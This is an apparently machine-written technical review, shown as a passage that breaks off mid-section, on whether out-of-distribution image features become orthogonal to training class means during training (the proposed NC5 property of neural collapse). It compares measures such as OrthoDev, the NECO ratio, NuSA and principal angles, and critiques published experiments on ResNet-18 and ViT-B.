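# Does out-of-distribution data become orthogonal to the training classes as a neural network trains?

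## Class features, neural collapse and the orthogonality claim

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten kinds of animal and vehicle in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. An ordinary network picks one of its known classes for any picture, even one that belongs to none of them. Researchers therefore distinguish in-distribution (ID) data, which come from the same distribution as the training set, from out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from classes or conditions absent from training. In 2023 a French group proposed that, as training proceeds, a network's internal representation of OOD data becomes orthogonal (perpendicular) to its representation of the training classes.

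The answer bears on whether a network represents unfamiliar inputs separately from familiar ones without being trained to, and whether detectors of unfamiliar inputs, for example in medical imaging or autonomous driving, can rely on that separation.

### Features and class means

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, split a classifier into two parts. All the layers except the last turn an image $x$ into a vector $h(x)$ of $p$ numbers, the features of that image. In a ResNet-18, a common, fairly small convolutional network, $p$ is 512. The last layer is linear. It has a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class $c$ and computes the score $\langle w_c, h\rangle + b_c$. The network picks the class with the highest score. Any part of $h$ that is perpendicular to all the weight vectors has no effect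 on the scores, but several OOD detectors measure it.

The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average feature of the training images in class $c$, and the global mean $\mu_G$ is the average over all classes. Subtracting the global mean removes what all the classes have in common and leaves the centred class mean $\mu_c - \mu_G$, which describes how class $c$ differs from the average.

The class subspace is the span of the centred class means. With $C$ classes of equal size, the centred means sum to zero, so any one of them follows from the others and the subspace has at most $C-1$ dimensions. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, that is at most 9 dimensions out of 512. The other 503 or more make up the orthogonal complement, where a feature could lie without resembling any class. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the class scores of ordinarily trained ResNets had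 a numerical rank of $C-1$, which is 9 on CIFAR-10 and 99 on the hundred-class CIFAR-100.

### Neural collapse

Practitioners often keep training a network after it has stopped making mistakes on its training set. The loss (the quantity that training minimises) can still fall, because the network can become more confident. Papyan and colleagues found that during this stretch, which they named the terminal phase of training, the features settle into a very regular arrangement. They called the process neural collapse and described it by four properties, in which the arrow means convergence as training continues.

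- NC1, variability collapse. The features of each class shrink onto their class mean. If $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, the average of $(h-\mu_c)(h-\mu_c)^\top$ over all training images, then $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF). The centred class means approach equal length, and the angles between them become equal and as wide as possible: $\cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$ for every pair of different classes.
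- NC3, self-duality. The weight vectors of the last layer line up with the centred class means. With $W$ for the matrix of weights, $M$ for the matrix whose columns are the centred means, and both scaled to unit size, $W^\top/\|W\|_F - M/\|M\|_F \to 0$.
- NC4, nearest class centre. The network's decision comes to agree with a simpler rule, which picks the class whose mean lies closest to $h$: $\arg\max_c \langle w_c,h\rangle + b_c \to \arg\min_c \|h-\mu_c\|$.

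The value $-1/(C-1)$ follows from the centring. If $C$ unit vectors add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine $a$, the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)a = 0$, so $a = -1/(C-1)$. No set of $C$ vectors can have all its pairwise cosines below this value, because a squared length cannot be negative.

Suppose three classes have the orthogonal means $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Their global mean is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. Subtracting it from each class mean gives the centred means, which are $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$ and its two rearrangements. These lie in a plane, the class subspace, which has $C-1=2$ dimensions. The cosine between any two centred means is $-\tfrac12$, an angle of 120 degrees. With ten classes the cosine is $-0.11$ and the angle is about 96 degrees, and with a thousand classes the centred means are nearly perpendicular.

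Papyan and colleagues based the four properties on 480 fully trained models, most of which differed only in learning rate. The models covered three families of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven image datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet. They were trained without data augmentation for 350 epochs, or passes through the data (300 on ImageNet). During training, the lengths of the centred means became more equal, their cosines moved towards $-1/(C-1)$, the weights converged on the means, and within-class variation kept falling well after the training error had reached zero. Test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points between the first epoch with zero training error and the end of training, but it fell in three of the 21 pairings of dataset and network, including two of the three on ImageNet.

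Neural collapse is a tendency, and networks trained on hard tasks may remain far from complete collapse. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse* measured NC1 by the ratio of within-class to between-class variation. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that this ratio is on the order of $10^{-4}$ on MNIST but stays above 1 on the reduced ImageNet used in the 2020 experiments, and that strong data augmentation also works against collapse. However, *MahaVar* (2026) reports that the trends toward collapse appear across architectures and tasks well before full convergence.

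*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) proves that collapse is the best attainable solution for broad classes of ResNets and transformers, but acknowledges that networks do not approach it on every dataset. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) stresses that collapse happens on the training data and does not guarantee a low test error.

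All four properties concern known classes, so their formulas don't restrict where the features of an unknown class fall. NC1 and NC2 describe training features, NC3 also involves the last layer's weights, and the 2020 team checked NC4 on test images from the same classes.

### Unseen classes and changed conditions

"Out of distribution" (OOD) covers two different situations. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles may receive a picture of an apple, which belongs to none of them. Or it may receive a blurry photograph of a dog, which belongs to a training class but looks different from the training images. This second case is called covariate shift. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that researchers agreed on calling unseen classes OOD, but some left covariate-shifted images out of their tests and others counted them as OOD.

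The difference matters for orthogonality. If the features of apples are perpendicular to all the class means, a detector can use that to flag them as out-of-distribution, but if the features of blurry dogs are too, the network has failed to recognise them as dogs.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for OOD detection, divides unseen classes into near OOD, which resembles the training classes, and far OOD, which does not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, near OOD consists of objects from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, such as bottles and apples, and far OOD consists of handwritten digits, house numbers (the SVHN dataset), textures and scenery. The team removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images because their content overlapped with CIFAR. Resemblance is hard to judge for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so the benchmark sorts its OOD datasets there by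 how poorly existing detectors perform on them. Near OOD for ImageNet is therefore partly defined by being hard to detect.

Researchers mostly compare detectors using two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. A detector gives each input a number, assumed here to be higher for inputs that look more like ID data. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random ID input gets a higher number than a random OOD input, so guessing yields 50% and perfect separation yields 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

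AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) tested the simplest detector, the network's highest class probability, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD data. Its AUROC was 85%, but its FPR95 was 67%, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepts 67% of the CIFAR-100 images. Unlike AUROC, FPR95 also depends on which group counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images.

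### The claim and its three readings

*NECO* is also where the orthogonality claim comes from. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2023, and Ben Ammar and colleagues published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024. They proposed a fifth property beside the four of neural collapse, ID/OOD orthogonality, or NC5. Their introduction words it broadly: as training advances, clusters of OOD data become more perpendicular to the simplex ETF of the ID classes. The formal statement is narrower. Write $\mu_G^{\mathrm{OOD}}$ for the average feature of all the images in an OOD dataset. Then for every training class $c$,

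$$\frac{\langle \mu_c,\ \mu_G^{\mathrm{OOD}}\rangle}{\|\mu_c\|\,\|\mu_G^{\mathrm{OOD}}\|} \to 0 .$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and zero means a right angle. As evidence, Ben Ammar and colleagues tracked the average size of this cosine, which they named OrthoDev, across checkpoints of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They used unseen classes as the OOD data.

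NC5 was first reported as an observation, but later papers have tended to treat it as more than that. Masarczyk and colleagues cite *NECO* as having demonstrated that neural collapse leads to this orthogonality. But the theorem in *NECO* assumes NC5, together with NC1 and NC2, and derives from them that the average OOD feature scores zero on the paper's own detector. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025), a study of how networks forget earlier tasks, goes further and defines a class as OOD for a network if its average feature is orthogonal to the class subspace. That definition makes the claim true of every OOD class, so it is no use for answering the empirical question.

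Their version also replaces the class means in the formula with centred ones, which are not equivalent. In the three-class example, if the average OOD feature is at the global mean, it is perpendicular to the class subspace, but its cosine with each uncentred class mean is 0.58. Abrahao (2026) states as a theorem in *GEODE* that the global mean is perpendicular to the centred class means whenever these form a simplex ETF. This is true in the example, but a simplex ETF alone does not guarantee it, because adding the same vector to every feature moves the global mean without changing the centred means.

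Apart from the question of centring, "ID/OOD orthogonality" can mean more than one thing. In the formula, the *mean* OOD feature is orthogonal to the class means. A detector judges one image at a time, so it would need *each* OOD feature to be orthogonal. If each one is, the mean is too, because an average of vectors perpendicular to a class mean is itself perpendicular to it. The converse is false. Suppose half of the OOD features equal $u+v$ and the other half $u-v$, where $v$ points along a class mean and $u$ is perpendicular to all the class means. The average is $u$, which is orthogonal to every class mean, but none of the individual features is orthogonal to the class mean along $v$. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge in a remark after their theorem that a zero score for the mean does not imply a zero score for every OOD input.

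Measurements on a real network suggest the gap is wide. In a ResNet-18 after ordinary training on CIFAR-10, Abrahao measured individual features' cosine with the nearest class mean and the fraction of their length that lies within the ID subspace.

| Images | Cosine with nearest class mean | Fraction of length in ID subspace |
|---|---|---|
| ID, training set | 0.958 | 0.981 |
| Near OOD | 0.719 | 0.953 |
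| Far OOD | 0.699 | 0.949 |

Orthogonal features would have values near zero in both columns. OOD features are further from the class means than training features are, but they lie overwhelmingly in the same few directions, and far-OOD features hardly differ from near-OOD ones. Individual OOD features in this network are therefore clearly not orthogonal to the training classes. Their mean could still be, since features that lean towards different classes can cancel when averaged.

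The remaining claim is that the mean OOD feature, or each OOD feature, becomes more nearly orthogonal to the training classes during training. This can be true even if the features never become orthogonal, as when a cosine falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and stays there. If the cosine was close to zero from the start and training did not change it, the features are orthogonal but the claim is false. Abrahao's table can't test the claim because it describes a single finished network, and the test requires measurements at several points in the same training run.

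## Ways to measure orthogonality, and how they can disagree

Tracking orthogonality during training requires a measure that can be computed at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the network at one moment of training). Researchers use several, and in the same network one can be zero while another is far from zero. The measures differ in whether they are computed from the average OOD feature or from each feature separately, in which point is used as the origin for the vectors, and in whether they are angles or lengths.

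### Measures of the average OOD feature

OrthoDev follows the formal statement of NC5 most closely. Ben Ammar and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{OrthoDev} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \left|\frac{\langle \mu_c,\ \mu_G^{\mathrm{OOD}}\rangle}{\|\mu_c\|\,\|\mu_G^{\mathrm{OOD}}\|}\right| .$$

Taking the absolute value stops positive and negative cosines from canceling, but the average can still be small even when the mean OOD feature closely matches one class. Suppose the class means are perpendicular and the mean OOD feature equals one of them. One cosine is 1 and the rest are 0, so OrthoDev is $1/C$, which is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.01 for a hundred. NC5 requires the cosine to be zero for every class, so the largest of the $C$ cosines is a stricter check than their average.

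Lanzillotta and colleagues use the class subspace instead. Write $S$ for this subspace and $P_S v$ for the projection of a vector $v$ onto it, which is the part of $v$ that lies in $S$. If $\mu_k$ is the average feature of an unseen class $k$, their condition is

$$P_S\,\mu_k = 0 .$$

This measure is centred because $S$ is the span of the centred class means. It also treats each OOD class separately, whereas $\mu_G^{\mathrm{OOD}}$ pools a whole dataset. If the mean of one unseen class points partly towards the dog class mean and the mean of another points partly away from it, these components can cancel, leaving the pooled mean orthogonal to the class subspace even though neither unseen class mean is.

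Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that, in a fully collapsed network whose last layer has no constants $b_c$, their condition holds exactly when the class scores, averaged over images of the unseen class, are all equal. This can happen even if the network is confident about every image, because confident predictions for different classes can average out.

The centred and uncentred measures are closely related because each class mean is the sum of its centred version and the global mean, $\mu_c = (\mu_c - \mu_G) + \mu_G$. A vector is therefore perpendicular to all the class means exactly when it is perpendicular to both the class subspace and the global mean. An OrthoDev of zero implies a centred projection of zero, but the reverse is false. The condition of Lanzillotta and colleagues does not require the vector to be perpendicular to the global mean.

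That requirement can account for most of OrthoDev's value. Suppose the mean OOD feature stays at the ID global mean throughout training, and the global mean is perpendicular to the class subspace. The centred projection is then zero, and the cosine with class $c$ is $\|\mu_G\|/\|\mu_c\|$. This ratio is close to 1 if the class means nearly coincide at the start. If they end up perpendicular to one another and equally long, it is $1/\sqrt{C}$, or 0.32 for ten classes and 0.10 for a hundred. OrthoDev would fall steeply, but only because the training classes had moved apart. So a fall in OrthoDev doesn't by itself show that the network has learned to place OOD data in separate directions.

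Ben Ammar and colleagues also measure the equal-angle property of NC2 with the OOD data counted as one extra class. If the $C+1$ centred means form a simplex ETF, the OOD mean has the same inner product with each class mean. It is then perpendicular to every difference between two class means, and these differences span the class subspace. This is another centred test of the average OOD feature, and a stricter one, because a simplex ETF also fixes the length of the centred OOD mean.

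### Measures of individual inputs

A detector needs a value for each image. For this, Ben Ammar and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the ID features vary most and ranks them by variance. With $P_d$ for the projection onto the first $d$ of these directions, the NECO ratio of a feature $h$ is

$$\mathrm{NECO}(h) = \frac{\|P_d\,h\|}{\|h\|} .$$

This ratio is the cosine of the angle between the feature and the subspace. It is 1 for a feature inside the subspace and 0 for a perpendicular one. At complete collapse, the ID features vary only between classes, so the first $C-1$ components span the class subspace. A ratio near zero for every OOD input would then mean that every OOD feature is nearly orthogonal to the class subspace.

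The average of these ratios can differ greatly from the ratio of the average feature. If the OOD features are again split between $u+v$ and $u-v$, with $v$ in the subspace and $u$ perpendicular to it and equally long, every input has a ratio of 0.71, but the mean feature has a ratio of 0. For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the network's largest class score. The product may work better for detection, but it is no longer a cosine, so it can't measure orthogonality.

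An older ratio uses the classifier's weight vectors in place of principal components. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, proposed null space analysis (NuSA), which computes

$$\mathrm{NuSA}(h) = \frac{\|P_W\,h\|}{\|h\|} ,$$

where $P_W$ is the projection onto the span of the weight vectors. The null space is the set of directions that have no effect on the class scores. A layer with more inputs than outputs always has such directions, and the last layer of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has at least 502 of them. Cook and colleagues included the ratio in the training loss, but it is just as easy to compute for an ordinary network.

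Under NC3 the weight vectors align with the centred class means, so at complete collapse NuSA equals the NECO ratio with $d = C-1$. Before then, the two measures can use different subspaces, and NuSA can change when only the weights change.

The residual is what remains of a feature after one removes its projection. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, use its length:

$$\mathrm{Residual}(h) = \|h' - P_d\,h'\|, \qquad h' = h - o .$$

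The vector $o$ shifts the origin to absorb the constants $b_c$, so that each class score becomes an inner product between $h'$ and a weight vector. The residual is zero for a feature inside the subspace and equals the feature's full length for a perpendicular one. To get their detection score, Wang and colleagues multiply the residual by a constant that makes its average over training images equal the average of the largest class score, then treat the result as the score of an extra, "virtual" class. The constant is the same for the whole network, so the virtual score is still a length.

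These per-input measures also use different points as the origin. The NECO formula measures $h$ from zero, and Wang and colleagues measure it from $o$. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) use the global mean, which they subtract from features before projecting them onto principal components.

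The classifier's outputs do not determine which origin is right. Adding the same vector $a$ to every feature and lowering each constant $b_c$ by $\langle w_c, a\rangle$ leaves every class score unchanged but changes the uncentred cosines. This shift does not affect measures that subtract the global mean from all features, including OOD ones. However, zero is a natural origin in networks whose features cannot be negative.

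### Angles between subspaces

One can also compare a subspace representing the training classes with one representing the OOD features, usually spanned by the OOD features' own leading principal components. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already found, and so on. If the columns of $Q_{\mathrm{ID}}$ and $Q_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the respective subspaces, the singular values of $Q_{\mathrm{ID}}^\top Q_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ are the cosines of these angles.

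The strictest test requires all the principal angles to be 90 degrees, which means every feature in the OOD subspace is orthogonal to every direction in the class subspace. However, a small first angle is weak evidence against orthogonality, because principal angles don't depend on how much the data vary in each direction. If the two subspaces share a direction, the first angle is zero whether that direction accounts for 1% or 90% of the OOD variance.

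Large subspaces also have to overlap. Two 300-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space share at least 88 dimensions, whatever the network has learned.

### An example in four dimensions

A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. The feature space has four dimensions, with unit vectors $e_1$ to $e_4$ along its axes, and there are three training classes. Collapse is complete, so every ID feature equals its class mean. In cases (a) and (b), the class means are $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, and the class subspace is the plane spanned by their differences.

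In case (a), every OOD feature is $e_4$. It is perpendicular to all the class means and to their differences, so OrthoDev, the centred projection and the NECO ratio are all zero.

In case (b), a third of the OOD inputs land on each class mean. Their average is the ID global mean, so the centred projection is zero, but OrthoDev is $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.577. Because each OOD input coincides with a training class, no detector that uses these features could separate OOD from ID inputs.

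In case (c), the class means are $e_1+e_4$, $e_2+e_4$ and $e_3+e_4$, and every OOD feature is $e_4$. The differences between the class means are the same as before, so the class subspace is unchanged, and the OOD features are perpendicular to it. But OOD and ID features now share the direction $e_4$, so OrthoDev is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.707.

The table gives all the measures, with $d=2$ components and the origin at zero for the NECO ratio and the residual.

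| Measure | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrthoDev | 0 | 0.577 | 0.707 |
| Centred projection of the OOD mean (length) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NECO ratio, each OOD input | 0 | 0.816 | 0 |
| NECO ratio, each ID input | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.577 |
| Residual length, each OOD input | 1 | 0.577 | 1 |
| Residual length, each ID input | 0.577 | 0.577 | 1.155 |
| Smallest principal angle | 90° | 0° | 90° |

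OrthoDev is higher in (c), where OOD inputs are easy to tell apart from ID inputs, than in (b), where they can't be told apart. The centred projection is zero in all three cases, so it can't distinguish an OOD class that has its own direction from one scattered over the training classes. The principal angle and the OOD inputs' NECO ratios and residuals all distinguish (b) from the other two cases. However, the residual is misleading in (c), where the ID features have the longer residuals because each contains the shared $e_4$ as well as a part of its own. Subtracting the global mean from every feature fixes this, leaving ID features with a residual of 0 and OOD features with one of 0.577.

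The OOD mean may need centring as well as the class means. Suppose we add $e_1$ to every feature in case (a), both ID and OOD. The class subspace is unchanged, but the OOD mean is now $e_1+e_4$, and its projection onto the subspace has length 0.816. If we subtract the global mean from the OOD mean before projecting, the length returns to zero. Lanzillotta and colleagues state their condition without this subtraction, but their plots include it.

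### Chance levels

Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For two random vectors in $p$ dimensions, with all directions equally likely, the expected absolute cosine is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi p)}$. This is 0.035 for the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18 and 0.029 for the 768 dimensions of ViT-B, a common vision transformer. An OrthoDev around 0.03 is therefore expected if the mean OOD feature is unrelated to the training classes. It would be good evidence that the mean is orthogonal, but explaining it would not require a mechanism that pushes OOD data away.

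The chance level is higher when comparing a vector with a subspace than with another vector. A random vector's projection onto a $d$-dimensional subspace has about $\sqrt{d/p}$ of the vector's length. With $p=512$, that is 0.13 for the nine-dimensional class subspace of CIFAR-10 and 0.44 for the 99-dimensional one of CIFAR-100. A NECO ratio of 0.4 would therefore indicate substantial overlap for a network trained on CIFAR-10, but none beyond chance for one trained on CIFAR-100.

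Detectors often use much larger subspaces. *In or Out?* (2023) gives the rule for the residual that Wang and colleagues suggested: 1,000 components if the features have at least 2,048 dimensions, 512 if they have between 768 and 2,048, and half the number of dimensions otherwise. A ResNet-18 would get 256 components, with a chance level of 0.71. Abrahao measured a fraction of 0.95 for OOD features in such a network, which is well above this and above the chance level for any subspace with fewer than about 460 dimensions.

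Principal angles need their own baseline because the first one is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. For two random nine-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space, the cosine of this angle is typically around 0.23, several times the typical size of the cosine between two random vectors.

### Non-negative features

These chance levels assume that coordinates are as likely to be negative as positive. In a standard ResNet, they are never negative, because the last convolutional block ends in a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network then averages the results over positions in the image, which keeps them nonnegative.

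The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their coordinates. If no coordinate is negative, this sum is zero only when every product is zero. Two non-negative feature vectors are therefore orthogonal only if each is zero wherever the other is positive. For OrthoDev to reach zero in a ResNet, the OOD images would have to produce zeros in every coordinate that is positive for any training class. This is hard to achieve because the network's features detect things like edges, textures and parts of objects, which training and OOD images share.

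Chance similarity is also much higher. In high dimensions, two vectors with independent, normally distributed coordinates have a cosine close to $1/\pi$, or 0.32, after their negative coordinates are set to zero. Averaging over image positions, as a ResNet does, tends to raise the cosine further by making the coordinates more even. A baseline of 0.035 is therefore far too low for uncentred ResNet features. The features of a vision transformer can be negative, so the constraint doesn't apply to them. This may be part of why Ben Ammar and colleagues found lower OrthoDev values in a vision transformer than in a ResNet-18.

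When features are non-negative, as in a ResNet, every OOD feature has an inner product of at least zero with every class mean, so these products cannot cancel in the average. An OrthoDev of exactly zero would therefore prove that every OOD feature is orthogonal to the class means. A small value would not, because a minority of inputs, or a group with short features, can lie close to a class mean and hardly affect the average. After centring, coordinates can be negative and the products can cancel again. This happens in case (b), where the centred projection is zero even though no original feature has a negative coordinate.

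### More classes than dimensions

If the class means span the whole feature space, no non-zero OOD feature can be orthogonal to all of them. This can happen when ViT-B is trained on ImageNet, because there are 1,000 classes and only 768 feature dimensions. The class means also can't form the ideal arrangement, a simplex ETF, which needs 999 dimensions for 1,000 classes. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge this, and give it as a reason for multiplying the NECO ratio by the largest class score.

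OrthoDev can be small even then. Suppose the thousand class means are spread evenly over all directions, meaning that the sum of their squared cosines with a vector is the same for every vector. The average squared cosine is then $1/768$, so OrthoDev is at most $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036, for any OOD mean, even one that coincides with a class mean. Yet the projection of the OOD mean onto the class subspace is the entire vector. With many classes, a low OrthoDev may therefore reflect only the number of dimensions.

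Lanzillotta and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into four tasks of 25 classes and inserted a layer before the classifier with only ten dimensions, too few for 25 class means to form a regular simplex. The features still collapsed onto their class means, and the weights still lined up with them. The cosines between centred class means had the average expected of a regular simplex, but their standard deviation was about 0.3, compared with about 0.1 in the ordinary network. The class means therefore had a different geometry from the one to which OOD data are supposed to be orthogonal.

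### Length and angle

A feature can have a short projection onto the class subspace because it is nearly orthogonal to that subspace or because the feature itself is short. For example, the vector $0.1\,e_1$ has a projection of length only 0.1 onto the line through $e_1$, even though its cosine with $e_1$ is 1. Measuring direction alone requires the cosine or an equivalent ratio, which divides out the feature's length.

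The main graph of OOD class means by Lanzillotta and colleagues shows the length of each mean's projection onto the class subspace. This length falls if the mean turns away from the subspace, but also if the mean shrinks without turning. Their theory predicts that under weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the mean feature of an OOD class tends to the zero vector. They describe this vector as trivially orthogonal to the class subspace. Its inner products are all zero, but it has no direction, so the cosine in NC5 is undefined.

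For a different experiment, in which the network rehearses some old images, the paper reports a more informative measure, the length of the class mean outside the subspace divided by its length inside. This ratio is the tangent of the angle between the mean and the subspace, so it does not depend on the mean's overall length. In 512 dimensions, a random vector would have a ratio of about 7.5 for ten classes and 2.0 for a hundred, so a ratio of 2 would be poor evidence of orthogonality in either case.

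Scatter plots are ambiguous in the same way. Ben Ammar and colleagues plot the features of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 along the first two principal components, and the OOD points gather around the origin. Features perpendicular to the class subspace would appear there, but so would short features, or long ones lying in the subspace's other seven dimensions.

The residual has the opposite problem. It grows with a feature's length, so a long feature that lies almost entirely inside the subspace can have a larger residual than a short one that is exactly perpendicular to it. For example, a feature of length 10 with a NECO ratio of 0.99 has a residual of 1.4, while a perpendicular feature of length 1 has a residual of 1. Differences in length can help a detector identify OOD inputs, but a residual that separates ID from OOD data doesn't show that the OOD data are orthogonal.

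### The number of principal components

The NECO ratio depends on $d$, the number of principal components used. Adding a component never shortens the projection, so an input's ratio never falls as $d$ grows, and it reaches 1 when $d$ equals the dimension of the feature space. Components beyond the first $C-1$ mainly describe how images of the same class vary. If $d$ is large enough to include one of these components, an OOD feature that lies along it has a high NECO ratio even if the feature is perpendicular to the class subspace.

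A small change to case (a) makes the result depend heavily on $d$. Suppose the ID features vary slightly within each class, so that half are 0.1 above their class mean along $e_4$ and half are 0.1 below. The first two components still span the class subspace and explain 98.5% of the ID variance, and the third, $e_4$, explains the remaining 1.5%. With two components, the OOD features at $e_4$ have a ratio of 0 and the ID features have a ratio of 0.81. Adding the third raises the OOD ratio to 1 and the ID ratio only to 0.82, so the OOD features go from orthogonal to the subspace to entirely inside it, and their ratio is now the higher of the two.

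For practical use, Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest taking enough components to explain at least 90% of the variance of the training features. Here the 90% rule would give two components, and a 99% rule would give three. In their tests on CIFAR-10, they used many more than nine components.

Choosing $d$ by a variance rule also makes checkpoints harder to compare. As the features collapse onto their class means, variation within classes shrinks and fewer components are needed to reach 90% of the variance. The subspace gets smaller, so the NECO ratios of OOD inputs can fall even if their features have not moved. Keeping $d$ fixed at $C-1$ avoids this and ties the measure to the class subspace.

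Subtracting the mean before running PCA can also change the result. Wang and colleagues compute their components from features measured from $o$, without subtracting the global mean. If the constants $b_c$ are zero, so is $o$, and the leading component in case (c) points along the global mean, which has a large part in the direction $e_4$. With this single component, OOD features have a higher ratio (0.87) than ID features (0.82). PCA on centred features leaves out the global mean, and the OOD ratio is zero.

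### What a sound test would report

Testing whether each OOD feature becomes orthogonal requires the distribution, at every checkpoint, of the cosine between each input's feature and the class subspace. An average is not enough, because a dataset with half its inputs at 0 and half at 0.8 has the same average as one with every input at 0.4. Ben Ammar and colleagues publish such histograms, but only for finished models. The histograms should also include ID test images, because new images, even ID ones, are unlikely to collapse as far as the training images.

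For the average OOD feature, a report should give OrthoDev, the largest cosine with any single class, the mean's length, and the centred projection as a fraction of that length. It should give these for each OOD class as well as for the pooled dataset. Readers can then compare the uncentred and centred values to tell whether OrthoDev is falling because OOD data is leaving the class subspace or because the global mean is getting shorter relative to the class means.

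Each number should also be compared with its chance level for the given $p$ and $d$. The formulas above give a first estimate of that level. An untrained network with the same architecture gives a better one, because its features have the same sign constraints and pooling and it processes the same images. It is also the starting point for measuring change during training. A pretrained network can't serve as that starting point, since it may already have learned from images like those in the OOD set.

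The experiment needs several runs with different random seeds, because a single curve can't show whether a small drop would happen again. Lanzillotta and colleagues used three seeds and changed the assignment of classes to tasks in each run. They observed that changing the assignment increased the variation in results for individual tasks, but it made the conclusions less dependent on one particular choice of known and unknown classes.

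## Measurements taken while networks train

Three studies relevant to NC5 track unseen classes during training. Ben Ammar and colleagues tracked OrthoDev itself. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a network on one group of classes after another and tracked how far the means of absent classes extended into the class subspace. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, tracked the cosine between individual samples' features and the classifier's weight vectors.

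### OrthoDev on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Ben Ammar and colleagues trained two networks, a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B, on CIFAR-10 and saved checkpoints at regular intervals. The ResNet-18 started from random weights and trained for 350 epochs (passes through the training images). The ViT-B had already learned to classify ImageNet-21K, a collection with about 21,000 classes, and was then fine-tuned (trained further on a new task) for 6,000 steps of 128 images each. That is about 15 epochs, so the ResNet-18 processed about 23 times as many CIFAR-10 images as the ViT-B did.

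At each checkpoint they computed OrthoDev for two OOD datasets, CIFAR-100 (near OOD) and SVHN (far OOD). They report that it converged to low values for both networks, and that the values were much lower for the ViT-B than for the ResNet-18. They then repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 and SVHN as OOD data, and describe the same pattern. They plot the results as curves, without a table of values, and describe the end values as "very low".

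ResNet-18 features are non-negative, so if the class means are equally long, an OOD mean that sits at the ID global mean has an OrthoDev of at least 0.32 on CIFAR-10 and 0.10 on CIFAR-100. A lower value would show that the OOD mean points in a different direction from the global mean. This threshold depends on the network.

The ViT-B has no such floor, since its features can be negative. Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that its lower OrthoDev may explain why their detector works better on it. However, the networks in their detection tests came from different training runs than the OrthoDev measurements. For those tests, the ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs and the CIFAR-10 ViT-B trained for 500 steps of 512 images, or about five passes through the data. The comparison also covers only two architectures, which differ in pretraining and in test accuracy (98.9% against 95.5% on CIFAR-10), so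 it can't link OrthoDev to detection.

The graphs also don't mark the epoch when the training error reaches zero, which is when the terminal phase of training starts. Their vertical lines mark the end of the learning-rate warm-up for the ViT-B and the drops in learning rate for the ResNet-18. A fall over the whole run therefore can't be assigned to the terminal phase, and much of it may happen while the network is still learning to classify. The curves are less specific about timing than Ben Ammar and colleagues' conclusion that OOD data become progressively more orthogonal during the terminal phase.

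They also switch between two of the three readings of NC5, citing consistently low values as evidence that OOD data become more orthogonal. Low values alone don't show a change during training. The ViT-B was pretrained, so even its first checkpoint is not the start of training.

### What pretraining contributes

The ImageNet experiment shows this problem clearly. Ben Ammar and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B, again pretrained on ImageNet-21K, on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K. They measured OrthoDev against five OOD datasets: textures, two collections of scenes (SUN and Places365), photographs of species (iNaturalist) and ImageNet-O, which its makers selected to be hard for detectors. At the first checkpoint OrthoDev was already 0.2 or lower on all five, and it fell only slightly after that. Their fine-tuning recipe lasts 18,000 steps of 256 images, fewer than four passes through the data.

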